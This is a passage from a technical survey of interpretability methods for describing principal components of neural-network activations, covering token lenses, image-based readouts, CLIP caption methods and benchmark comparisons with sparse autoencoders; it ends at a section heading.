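Applying the lens to a component gives the score e_w · J_ℓu. In the "rain" and "coat" example, J_ℓ has 3 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and the score correctly ranks "rain" first. The lens suits components better than whole activations in one respect, because derivatives describe the effects of changes. A component is a direction of change, while a whole activation also contains the mean. To include the final normalisation, a researcher can compare the logits from the average final activation plus cJ_ℓu with those from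 the average minus cJ_ℓu, where c is the component's standard deviation.

The average can hide effects that vary with context. If a component raises the logit of "bank" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero. A weak readout therefore doesn't show that the component is unused. Averaging squared derivatives would show that the component has an effect, but not which tokens it promotes.

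Early layers remain hard to interpret with tokens. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the lens's token vectors lie in a small subspace and the readouts are mostly noise. Many components from these layers would probably get similar token lists, because J_ℓ maps them into the same few directions. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether early layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to read it. Even in middle layers, they sometimes couldn't make sense of the top tokens.

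### How much variance the Jacobian lens can describe

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space of a layer as the set of positively weighted sums of a few of the lens's token directions, usually no more than 25. At the middle layers they measured, the J-space part of an activation explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. At least by this measure, most of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations has no short description in these tokens.

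If a component with 40% of the variance pointed along a single token direction, that direction alone would raise the J-space share well above 10%. So very large components in these layers are unlikely to be nameable by a single token.

A small share of the variance can have a large effect on a model's answers. For each unspoken concept in a set of 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part of the resulting vector typically contained 10% to 15% of its variance. When they swapped only this part with the same part of another concept's vector, the answer changed as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping only the rest of the vector worked in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

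The J-space isn't a subspace, so principal angles don't apply to it. There are more token directions than dimensions, and in the middle layers they span most of the residual stream. To test how well the J-space describes a component u, a researcher can measure how much of u the best combination of 25 token directions with positive weights reproduces, using random directions as a baseline. u and −u need separate fits because a combination that fits one will not fit the other.

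A faster check is whether a few tokens stand out. Gurnee and colleagues did this for the directions of a sparse autoencoder, using the excess kurtosis of all the token scores. Excess kurtosis is zero for a normal distribution and high when a few scores are extreme. One autoencoder direction, for numerical limits and ranges, had an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. Another, for the loop variable in some computer code, had an excess kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to its meaning. At most about 15% of the directions in any layer passed the threshold, after excluding those that trigger the next word. The others were mostly about syntax and formatting.

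The same calculation works for a principal component. Components that track position or punctuation would probably have low values, like the autoencoder directions for formatting. But a component with a low value can still be meaningful. For example, it could clearly separate thousands of common words from thousands of rare ones without any single token standing out.

### Singular vectors of the Jacobian

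Decoding the Jacobian itself gives token lists for the directions that the later layers amplify most. Its singular value decomposition consists of directions qᵢ at layer ℓ, directions pᵢ at the final layer and singular values σᵢ, with:

J_ℓqᵢ = σᵢpᵢ

The token list for qᵢ comes from multiplying pᵢ by the unembedding matrix. If the Jacobian starts at the input embeddings, a researcher can also compare qᵢ with those embeddings, which gives separate token lists for the input and the output.

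A component's list under the Jacobian lens is a mixture of these lists:

WJ_ℓu = Σᵢ σᵢ (qᵢ · u) Wpᵢ

In the earlier example, the component (0.6, 0.8) is closer to the second singular direction, but the first contributes 1.8 to the sum and the second only 0.4. A component's description can therefore come from a direction that is only a minor part of the component. Listing the largest terms of the sum shows whether this has happened.

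As with the singular vectors of a weight matrix, the directions that J_ℓ amplifies most are not necessarily the ones along which the activations vary. Replacing J_ℓ with J_ℓC^½, where C is the covariance matrix of the activations, accounts for both amplification and variance.

A Jacobian can also describe a single text. Gurnee and colleagues mention a "detached" Jacobian, a matrix that exactly reproduces the network's output for one input by treating some of the network's input-dependent nonlinear parts as constants. Its singular vectors describe that input more exactly, but they change with the text. A principal component stays the same for the whole dataset, so a token list from one text's Jacobian may not describe the component in other texts.

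### Names longer than one token

To read longer words, Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word but stop just before it. They averaged the activations at the ends of these passages to get μ_w, then computed:

t_w = (C + ρI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over all the words, C is the covariance matrix of the same activations, and ρ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. An activation's score for the word is its dot product with t_w.

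For a principal component, the formula becomes very simple. If the components come from the same covariance matrix, then:

t_w · uₖ = (μ_w − μ) · uₖ / (λₖ + ρ)

Because the denominator is the same for every word, the template lens ranks words by the average score of the passages that lead up to them. A researcher can get the same ranking without inverting any matrix.

On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, the Jacobian lens got much worse as the word for that step grew from one token to four. The template lens did about equally well at every length. Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven inside the model changed the nationality in the answer from Russian to German. However, it relies on correlations and sometimes shows the answer instead of the intermediate step in early layers, as the tuned lens does. A few words ranked near the top for many unrelated texts, and Gurnee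 and colleagues removed them from the vocabulary.

Another method, the oracle lens, trains a language model to suggest whole phrases whose template vectors add up to a given activation. For an activation from a model reading an email in a test scenario, the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and", where the Jacobian lens had found only "black". The oracle is trained on real activations, so a component on its own would be unlike its training data. It would be more sensible to give the oracle the mean activation plus or minus a multiple of the component, though that would still differ from the training data.

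### LatentLens

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, replace vocabulary vectors with a large library of contextual embeddings. They find the embeddings nearest to an activation and return the words and sentences those embeddings came from. They developed the method for language models that accept images, where each image patch enters the residual stream as a "visual token".

The library contains the activations of 2.99 million short image captions at eight layers. For an activation h, the method finds the stored vectors r, from any of the eight layers, with the highest cosine similarity to h. For example, a visual token showing part of a tower might match "clocks" in the caption "stone tower with gold clocks".

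Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models, using GPT-5 to judge whether at least one of the top five words fitted the marked part of the image. By this standard, an average of 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, compared with 32% with input embeddings and 24% with the logit lens. The judge agreed substantially with human raters on 1,020 examples. Part of the difference between methods may arise because LatentLens takes its words from captions, which are more likely to fit a photograph than random vocabulary items. Having the judge score five random caption words per patch would show how much of the difference this explains.

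Visual tokens in the first layers most resembled text representations from middle layers, roughly 8 to 16. This also suggests that the input and output vocabularies can be the wrong comparison, even for vectors that have just entered the model.

For a component, a researcher should compare u with the centred vectors r − μ. If the library vector has score s on the component, the cosine is:

cos(u, r − μ) = s / |r − μ|

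The dot product with the component is the score s, so ranking by it would list the inputs with the highest scores. The cosine is highest for inputs whose centred activations contain little besides the component. A token with a score of 10 and a centred activation of length 40 has a cosine of 0.25, while one with a score of 4 and a length of 5 has a cosine of 0.8. The second may be the clearer example of the component, even though its score is lower.

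Principal components normally have low cosines with activations. If a component explains 5% of the variance, its typical cosine with a centred activation is about √0.05, or 0.22. Whole activations can match each other much more closely, so a threshold chosen for them would reject most components. The tokens with the lowest cosines also matter because they describe the other end of the component's axis.

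The library limits what the method can find. Image captions contain no computer code and few legal arguments, so they can't describe a component that separates the two. A library of general text would be better for a language model, preferably text that wasn't used to compute the components. The library's size seems to matter less than its coverage, since Krojer and colleagues got similar results with 1% of their captions.

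### A rival built from attention heads

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, go back to vocabulary vectors but transform the activation first. They placed random words on photographs, asked four image-reading models to transcribe them and looked for the attention heads that produced the right word. Replacing the outputs of the top 10% of heads with their averages left the models unable to read. The same heads could also name things that weren't text. When the researchers redirected them to a bird's wing, one model answered "feathers".

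An attention head applies two fixed matrices to whatever it attends to, W_V and then W_O. Adding up their products for the selected heads gives one matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

The resulting "verbalization lens" applies the logit lens to Lh. It produced readable words from layer 0, where the ordinary logit lens gave mostly noise.

Feucht and colleagues compared the new lens with LatentLens using the same kind of automated judge. On Llava-Next-34B, where LatentLens had done poorly in the early and middle layers, the new lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher on average. On the other models the two were about equal. LatentLens therefore isn't always the better choice, but a large gap on one model doesn't show that the new lens is better in general.

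The new score for a component u is e_w · Lu. The matrix L comes directly from the model's weights, but the choice of heads depends on a task with images. For a text-only model, a researcher would have to find heads that do a similar job, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The lens captures only what these heads can transmit, so it would miss components that act through other heads or the MLPs.

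### Checking a lens against the network

| Readout | Score for component u | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | e_w · u | Only the unembedding matrix | Ignores later layers |
| Tuned lens | e_w · Au | A trained map for each layer | Mistakes correlation for effect |
| Jacobian lens | e_w · J_ℓu | Derivatives on up to 1,000 short texts | Opposite effects cancel out |
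| Template lens | Average score before word w | Passages written for each word | Correlational, with a fixed word list |
| LatentLens | s / \|r − μ\| | A library of contextual embeddings | Limited to subjects in the library |
| Verbalization lens | e_w · Lu | A task that identifies suitable heads | Misses other routes through the network |

The tests described here used whole activations, concept vectors and autoencoder directions. Their results may not carry over to principal components, which often mix several features and include the effects of position and massive activations.

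When two lenses disagree about a component, running the network with that component changed can help settle the disagreement. For each of several hundred new texts, one can add c times the component to the activation at one position, run the remaining layers and record the logits, then repeat this with c times the component subtracted. The average difference in logits shows which tokens the component promotes at that layer, without assuming that the later layers are linear.

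The spread of the logit differences across texts is as informative as their average. If the logit for "bank" rises sharply in some texts and falls in others, the component has an effect that no single token list can describe. If hardly any logit changes in any text, the component may still affect later positions, so the measurements should include those positions too.

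## How can components be described with images and image embeddings?

Researchers can describe a component of a vision model in three main ways. They can show the images with the highest and lowest scores, find or generate images that change step by step along the component, or compare the component with captions in a joint image–text space. With the first two methods, a person has to look at the images and name the component. The third method names it automatically, but only from a list of captions the researcher has prepared.

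### Images with extreme scores

Researchers can rank images using only their scores on a component. Most activations in a vision model belong to one position in the image, so researchers should show the region that the position responds to (its receptive field) instead of the whole image.

Showing only the images with the most extreme scores exaggerates what a component does. If the scores are normally distributed, the top nine of 50,000 images lie about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while half of all images lie within 0.7 standard deviations of it. Most images are in between the extremes, but seeing nine beaches at one end and nine offices at the other might suggest that the component sorts images into two kinds. Adding a few rows of images from the middle of the range corrects this impression.

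Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, computed the principal components of activations from trained networks such as CLIP and AlexNet on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then split all the photographs at the median score of each leading component, so three components give eight groups. They trained new networks to predict these groups. The new networks' activations resembled responses in higher visual areas of humans and macaques as closely as, or more closely than, those of networks trained on all 1,000 categories.

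Groups based on the components of raw pixels did worse than groups from an untrained network, so the leading components of a trained network seem to order images by something more useful than brightness and contrast. But they don't necessarily divide images into natural kinds. When Mehta and Bonner divided images into four groups using AlexNet's first two components, the groups overlapped in AlexNet's activations.

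### Generating images along a component

Instead of comparing real images, which usually differ in many ways, a researcher can choose a point μ + su on the component's axis and adjust an artificial image until the network's activation is close to that point. In their 2020 study of Gabor filters and InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues did this by maximising the average cosine similarity between the chosen point and the activations at every position. They adjusted the image's frequencies because adjusting its pixels directly gave pictures that looked like noise. The resulting picture therefore depends partly on how the researcher represents the image.

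Cosine similarity also makes the ends of a component look more uniform than they are. If the mean has length 10 and is perpendicular to the component, raising the score from 0 to 10 turns the target 45°. Raising it from 10 to 20 turns the target another 18°, and raising it from 20 to 30 adds only 8°.

Another common method, activation maximisation, makes the score as high as possible and leaves everything else free to change. Minimising the squared distance between an activation a and the target avoids this:

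|a − (μ + su)|² = (s_a − s)² + |r|²

Here s_a is the activation's score on the component and r is the part of a − μ perpendicular to u. The first term matches the score, and the second penalises every other departure from the average activation.

Generated images are not necessarily easier to understand than real ones. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, people judged which of two squares in an image, when covered, changed a unit's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no images to explain the unit, 68% with generated images, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as images from the dataset. The test used single units rather than components, but it gives little reason to start with generated images when real ones are available.

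### The AlexNet study

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared principal components with individual neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They took one activation vector from a random position in each ImageNet image, before the layer's nonlinearity. For each component and neuron, they chose points between the lowest and highest observed values, then found the image patches whose activations were closest to each point by the Euclidean distance above. Each patch was the size of the layer's receptive field. The patches, placed in order, show what changes along the component or neuron.

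To test whether people could see the change, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of each sequence, one in the correct order and one shuffled. The participants had to pick the version with a coherent transition from left to right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers, fc1 and fc2.

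This task measures whether people can see a gradual change. They don't have to name it, so two people could choose correctly while disagreeing about what they saw. A component that mixes two properties can also pass, as long as both change smoothly. In the earlier example of a component that combined legal and formal language, readers could probably have ordered texts without noticing the mixture. The task also doesn't test whether anyone can predict the score of a new image, or whether the network uses the component.

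Differences in variance may explain part of the advantage. In fc1, explaining 80% of the variance takes either the first 42 components or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. On average, these components therefore have about 66 times the variance of these neurons, and about 8 times the standard deviation. A sequence along such a component covers much more distance, so the change is easier to see against the other differences between patches. Randomly rotating the 42 components within their subspace would be a useful control. If people could order the resulting sequences equally well, that would be evidence that the subspace is easier to interpret than the neurons, but not that the principal components are easier to interpret than other axes within it.

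With 42 components instead of 2,782 neurons, there is much less to interpret. Dey and colleagues estimated in 2020 that interpreting one direction by hand takes about two minutes. At that rate, the components would take less than an hour and a half, and the neurons about 93 hours. The smaller number doesn't show that components are easier to interpret, since PCA always explains at least as much variance as the same number of neurons.

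They also removed components or neurons cumulatively, from highest to lowest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy faster than removing neurons did, which is evidence that the network depends on the high-variance subspace. But removing ten components takes away much more variance than removing ten neurons, so the comparison doesn't show that a component matters more per unit of variance. Comparing accuracy after removing equal shares of variance would test that.

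An online demo also shows components of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but the user study and ablations covered only AlexNet. The researchers describe PCA as far from an ideal decomposition, because it gives a linear view of curved structures.

### GANSpace

In an image generator, a researcher can change a component and look at the result directly. Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, did this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators turn a random vector z into a picture. One of these generators, StyleGAN, first turns z into another vector w, which controls all the later layers. Härkönen and colleagues sampled a million of these w vectors, ran PCA on them, and edited pictures with:

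w′ = w + Vx

The columns of V are the principal components, and each entry of x works like a slider for one of them.

BigGAN, another generator, has no such w, so they ran PCA on the activations of its first linear layer and used regression to find the matching directions in z. Suppose the layer computes y = Az + b, where the coordinates of z are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The covariance matrix of y is then C = AAᵀ. For a component v with eigenvalue λ, the regression gives the direction Aᵀv/λ. Moving z by this vector changes y by:

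A(Aᵀv/λ) = Cv/λ = v

The edit therefore moves the activation exactly one unit along the component.

In a version of StyleGAN2 trained on faces, the first component mostly changed apparent gender, while the second mixed head rotation with gender. Applying the second component only to the first three layers rotated the head with less change in gender. In every model examined, large changes in layout and viewpoint occurred only within roughly the first 20 components, while later ones changed details and backgrounds.

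The researchers also compared components with random directions, using pictures of cats. When they fixed the scores on the first eight components and randomised the other 504, the pose and camera angle stayed roughly constant while the cat and background varied. When they fixed eight random directions instead, almost everything varied. This is direct evidence that some components control recognisable attributes of the output. However, the researchers chose the named edits by hand, often after trying different ranges of layers.

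An edit often changes more than its label describes. Making a car "sportier" also put it on an open road, and turning a dog's head often opened its mouth. The effect also depends on the starting picture. For example, the "wrinkles" edit aged adults but hardly changed children. A component's label may therefore describe its effect on some images but not others.

How far the slider moves also matters. The first ten or so components worked well within about two standard deviations of the mean, but the pictures became unrealistic beyond that. An edit for face roundness, based on a much later component, worked from −20 to 20 standard deviations. Generated faces almost never differ that much along the component, so a change visible only at such settings shows what the generator can produce rather than how its usual pictures vary.

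Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found that GANSpace edits can be highly entangled, and got cleaner edits by replacing PCA with ICA. Härkönen and colleagues had found that StyleGAN2's component scores were nearly independent and close to normally distributed. ICA could still find structure in such scores, because a mixture of many independent variables also looks nearly normal.

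### Captions for a component

To compare a component u of the last layer of CLIP's image encoder with text, the researcher applies the encoder's projection P, which maps u to Pu in the joint image-text space, ignoring normalisation. The researcher then ranks candidate captions by the dot product of their embeddings with Pu and reads both ends of the list, as with tokens. For components of earlier layers, this method has the same weakness as the logit lens.

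A caption can follow a component closely even if the two directions are far apart. Suppose the PCA uses the joint embeddings themselves, and let t be a caption direction of length one. Because Cu = λu, the correlation between an image's score on the component and its coordinate along t is:

√λ (u · t) / √(tᵀCt)

For example, suppose the component's variance λ is 0.1 in a joint space of 512 dimensions, and the variance in every other direction is 0.001. A caption with a cosine of 0.3 to the component has a correlation of 0.95 with its scores. But even a random direction, with a typical cosine of 0.044, has a correlation of about 0.4. Many captions will correlate with a component that has very large variance, so a good caption must correlate clearly more strongly than unrelated ones on images that weren't used to choose it.

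### TextSpan

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, search for captions that explain variance instead of finding components first and naming them afterwards. They first write CLIP's image embedding as a sum of direct contributions from every layer. Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. In one large CLIP model, replacing all the MLPs' direct contributions with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.25% to 74.12%.

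Each attention layer's contribution is in turn a sum over its attention heads. Their algorithm, TextSpan, describes one head at a time:

1. Collect the head's projected outputs for many images as rows of a matrix C, and the embeddings of candidate captions as rows of a matrix R. (C here is not the covariance matrix.) Project the captions onto the space that the head's outputs span.
2. Compute each caption's dot product with every head output, and choose the caption whose dot products vary most across images.
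3. Remove that caption's direction from both the head outputs and the remaining captions.
4. Repeat until there are enough captions.

ChatGPT generated the candidate captions. The algorithm chooses captions to explain as much of the head's variance as possible. It chooses them one at a time because finding the best set has no simple solution like PCA's. The dot product grows with the length of a caption's projected embedding, which favours captions whose embeddings lie mostly within the head's output space.

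Suppose a head's outputs have variance 9 along one axis and 4 along the other. The caption "a dog" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and "a puppy in snow" has (0, 1). The variance is 0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 4 = 7.2 along "a dog" and 4 along "a puppy in snow", so TextSpan picks "a dog" first. That direction explains 55% of the total variance, compared with 69% for the first principal component. TextSpan then subtracts the part of "a puppy in snow" that lies along "a dog", which leaves (−0.48, 0.64) as the second direction. Every later caption also has the earlier directions removed, so from the second caption onwards, a label only partly describes its direction.

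| | PCA | TextSpan |
|---|---|---|
| Possible directions | Any | Captions from a prepared list |
| Name | None | The chosen caption |
| Variance explained by m directions | The maximum possible | At most as much as PCA |
| Main risk | A component mixes several concepts | The right caption is missing from the list |

In a large CLIP model, the top captions for one head were all places, such as the Arizona desert and Seoul. The top captions for some other heads were mainly about numbers, letters, colours or shapes, but not every head had such a clear role. Gandelsman and colleagues tested some of their labels on Waterbirds, a dataset where the background misleads classifiers about the type of bird. Removing heads associated with the misleading cue raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 48% to 73%. This supports the labels of those heads, but not every caption listed for them.

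TextSpan mainly describes the first principal component for some heads but not for others. In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) chose five captions for each head with TextSpan and five for its first component alone. The two sets were extremely similar for some heads but differed substantially for others, whose roles therefore seem to be spread over several components.

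Basile and colleagues also examined several types of vision transformer, including CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. On average, the first component explained about 50% of a head's variance in early layers but about 10% in late ones. A single component therefore usually leaves out the most variance in the late layers, which TextSpan describes.

Later work extends the method beyond whole heads. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) argues that a model with few heads must put several concepts in each, so it studies neuron-head pairs instead. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) needs no images, because it applies singular value decomposition to each head's weights and describes the resulting directions with a few text concepts. These directions, like those from GPT-2's weight matrices, generally differ from the principal components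 of the head's outputs. The original decomposition is still used, for example to audit 384 heads in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026).

### The gap between images and captions

CLIP's images and captions share a space but occupy separate parts of it. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) measures this modality gap as the difference between the two average embeddings:

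Δ = μ_image − μ_text

Changing the size of the joint space doesn't remove the gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) reports distances of 0.34 to 0.35 in models whose embeddings had between 64 and 512 coordinates. In an experiment in *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024), the contrastive training that matches images with captions created the gap. There was no gap before training, but afterwards a linear classifier could separate images from captions perfectly.

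The gap between image and text embeddings can easily become the first principal component. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 among images, about 0.3 among captions, and about zero between images and captions. For vectors of length one, the average similarity within a large set equals the squared length of the set's mean. Each mean is therefore about 0.55 long, and the two means are nearly perpendicular, so they are about √0.6 ≈ 0.77 apart.

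If a researcher pools equal numbers of images and captions, the gap adds a variance of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 along one direction, while the remaining variance of 0.7 is spread over hundreds of dimensions. The first component would then probably separate images from captions and account for at least 18% of the variance, whatever the pictures show.

Image and text embeddings each need to be centred with their own mean, because subtracting a single mean from both leaves the gap between them in place. A component of image embeddings describes how images differ from the average image, so the matching text vector is t − μ_text, which describes how a caption differs from the average caption. As with token vectors, centring can change the captions' ranking by cosine but not by dot product. But without centring, every caption might have a negative score, even those that describe the component's positive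 end. Centring can also change which captions TextSpan chooses, because the part that all captions share affects how much their dot products vary across images.

Centring doesn't always close the gap. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that centring reduced the gaps for six models from between 0.77 and 1.13 to between 0.34 and 0.46. Some gap can remain if the means come from a different dataset or if the researcher rescales the vectors afterwards. The two sets can also have equal means but different spreads. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) therefore matches the standard deviation of each coordinate as well, but this treats the coordinates as independent, so it can't correct differences in how they vary together.

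### Image patches in a language model

In many language models that accept images, a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, and a projector maps these vectors into the residual stream as visual tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbedLens, which lists the input word embeddings with the highest cosine similarity to each visual token. Fan and colleagues chose input embeddings over the unembedding matrix because they wanted to know what a token contains before the language model processes it.

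Fan and colleagues found three groups of visual tokens. Sink tokens are nearly identical across images, and include tokens with very large activations in the vision encoder and others that attract attention inside the language model. In a model built on LLaMA2-7B, they identify the second kind by coordinates 1415 and 2533, which also contain the model's massive activations on text. Dead tokens also vary little between images, but they receive little attention. The rest, about 60%, are alive tokens, which contain information about the particular image.

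The effects of removing tokens support this division. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 scored an average of 52.7 on a set of image tasks. It scored 52.8 without its sink tokens and 53.7 without its dead tokens, which were about 30% of the total. Removing the same number of other tokens at random lowered the score to 50.1.

The word lists alone don't separate the groups, because every vector has a nearest word. The nearest words to the two kinds of sink token were the fragments "igh" and "jav". Only about 2% of tokens inside the outline of a labelled object had the object's name among their nearest words at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. This test is strict, since a patch of a dog might be closer to "fur" than to "dog". Input embeddings did much better in the LatentLens study, which accepted any fitting word among the top five.

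A single token can also contain several properties. In a small test with objects shrunk to fit one patch, the model recognised six objects and correctly answered questions about colour and number for five of them. One word would not fully describe such a token, and a component computed from many such tokens could mix the same properties.

These groups would distort a PCA on all the visual tokens. If 30% of tokens lie close to a fixed vector at distance L from the average of the others, this difference adds a variance of about 0.21L². The first component could then separate dead tokens from the others, and its nearest words would be fragments. Removing sink and dead tokens before PCA avoids this.

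The researcher can then compare the components with centred word embeddings. But both Fan et al. and Krojer et al. found that visual tokens match the language model's middle layers better than its input. After extra training, LLaVA scored 53.3 when visual tokens skipped the early layers and entered at layer 5. Contextual embeddings from the middle layers are therefore a better first choice than input embeddings for describing components of visual tokens.

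## How do principal components compare with neurons and learned features?

Principal components usually do worse than sparse autoencoder features in tests of naming, and worse than directions fitted with labels in tests of concept detection and steering. When researchers try to locate a variable that the model uses, components do about as well as the individual coordinates of the activation, or somewhat worse. But PCA gets very different amounts of help in these tests, so its rank in one is weak evidence of its rank in another.

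### Naming scores

Two papers from 2023 made sparse autoencoders popular in research on language models. In one of them, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with PCA on the residual stream of a small Pythia model. They scored each direction with a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 receives fragments of text with the direction's activation on every token and writes a description. A second language model uses only the description to predict the activations on other fragments. The naming score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

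Autoencoder features scored well above principal components, though ICA did about as well in layer 4 and the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer. The other paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), mainly compared autoencoder features with the neurons of a one-layer transformer. The features scored higher with both a human rater and an automated method. But neurons are a weak baseline. In the AlexNet study, people also did better with principal components than with neurons.

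A good description of a principal component can get a low naming score. Suppose a component's scores are normally distributed, and a description perfectly identifies the top 5% of tokens but doesn't distinguish among the rest. Its correlation with the scores over all tokens is about 0.47. For a sparse feature that is equally active on 5% of tokens and zero elsewhere, an equally good description has a correlation of 1. A description based on a component's highest scores also misses the lowest-scoring tokens. Part of the autoencoders' lead may therefore come from the sparsity of their features.

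A high score doesn't show that the network has learned the named concept either. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found automated naming scores similar to those for trained transformers. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the input tokens, so a feature can respond to one word and get an accurate description. Running PCA on a randomly initialised copy of the network would therefore be a useful control.

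### Detecting a concept

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a fixed set of concepts. It uses 500 concept descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that contain the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 that don't. The test texts also include hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense.

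They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows these results and the steering scores explained below, both averaged over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
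| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA did poorly partly because of how Wu and colleagues fitted it. They used only the texts containing the concept, subtracted the mean activation and took the first component. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the tokens share, so the concept adds variance only because some tokens express it and others don't. The first component will follow the concept only if nothing else adds more variance, and position and punctuation often do. Fitting PCA to all the texts made no significant difference.

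A component's arbitrary sign can also lower the average AUROC. Reversing a component turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, and the published procedure apparently doesn't use labels to choose the sign. An average of 0.652 could in principle come from components that all reach 0.9 with the right sign but have the wrong sign for 31% of the concepts. Wu and colleagues call PCA's better-than-random result impressive for an unsupervised method.

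The LAT result isn't a fair test of matched prompts, because Wu and colleagues paired activations at random. PCA on the differences between randomly paired activations finds roughly the same directions as PCA on the activations themselves. Wu and colleagues also scaled every difference to length one, which limits the influence of extreme activations and may explain why LAT scored higher than PCA.

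The difference of means was the best method, but the test is easier than it looks, since word counts reached 0.914 without using the network's activations. The texts with the concept also came from a different model than the texts without it, so methods trained on both sets could partly learn to recognise the writer. Hard negatives, which GPT-4o mini also wrote, limit this advantage. Making the concept rare, at about 1% of texts, hardly changed the ranking but made the results for PCA and LAT substantially worse.

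### Steering

In the steering test, Wu and colleagues added a multiple of each direction to the activations while Gemma answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each concept and method, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best steering strength and five others to test it.

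PCA scored less than half as high as the difference of means, and also lower than autoencoders. All three scored far below prompting.

The linear classifier detected concepts almost perfectly but steered slightly worse than PCA. One likely reason is that, as with ICA, the vector used to compute a concept's score can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activation. Suppose a concept moves the activation along (1, 0), and the two coordinates each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear classifier uses a direction proportional to (1, −0.9), because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. Steering along (1, −0.9) also changes the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. Autoencoders have an encoder vector for detecting each feature and a separate decoder vector for steering, while PCA uses the same vector for both.

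In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark underestimated autoencoders. They obtained feature labels from Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They measured how well each feature's activity predicted each tag, then kept the 50 best matches after excluding rare tags and features with little apparent effect on the output. They also used different layers of Gemma 2 9B and sparser autoencoders, and they set a feature to a fixed value instead of adding its direction.

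With labels from several of the forums, autoencoders steered about as well as the benchmark's reference for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, which scored about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still worked better. Sparsity and the filter for output effects made only modest differences. Setting features to a fixed value probably isn't the main reason for the improvement, because when Wu and colleagues tried it earlier, their average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088.

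Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. They say the original benchmark used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen did use more answers to choose the strength, generating 20 for each combination of feature and strength, and used repeated cross-validation.

The better labels seem to matter most. Prompting also improved with them, which suggests that the new concepts were easier, but easier concepts alone would not explain why autoencoders nearly caught up with prompting on the rating for including the concept. The two studies also chose directions differently. The original benchmark starts with a concept and tests methods for finding its direction, while the reply keeps the features that best match some tag. The reply shows that well-chosen autoencoder features can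 steer effectively, but Jørgensen and Hansen did not rerun PCA or the difference of means on the new concepts, so we don't know how the methods rank on them.

### Locating a variable that the model uses

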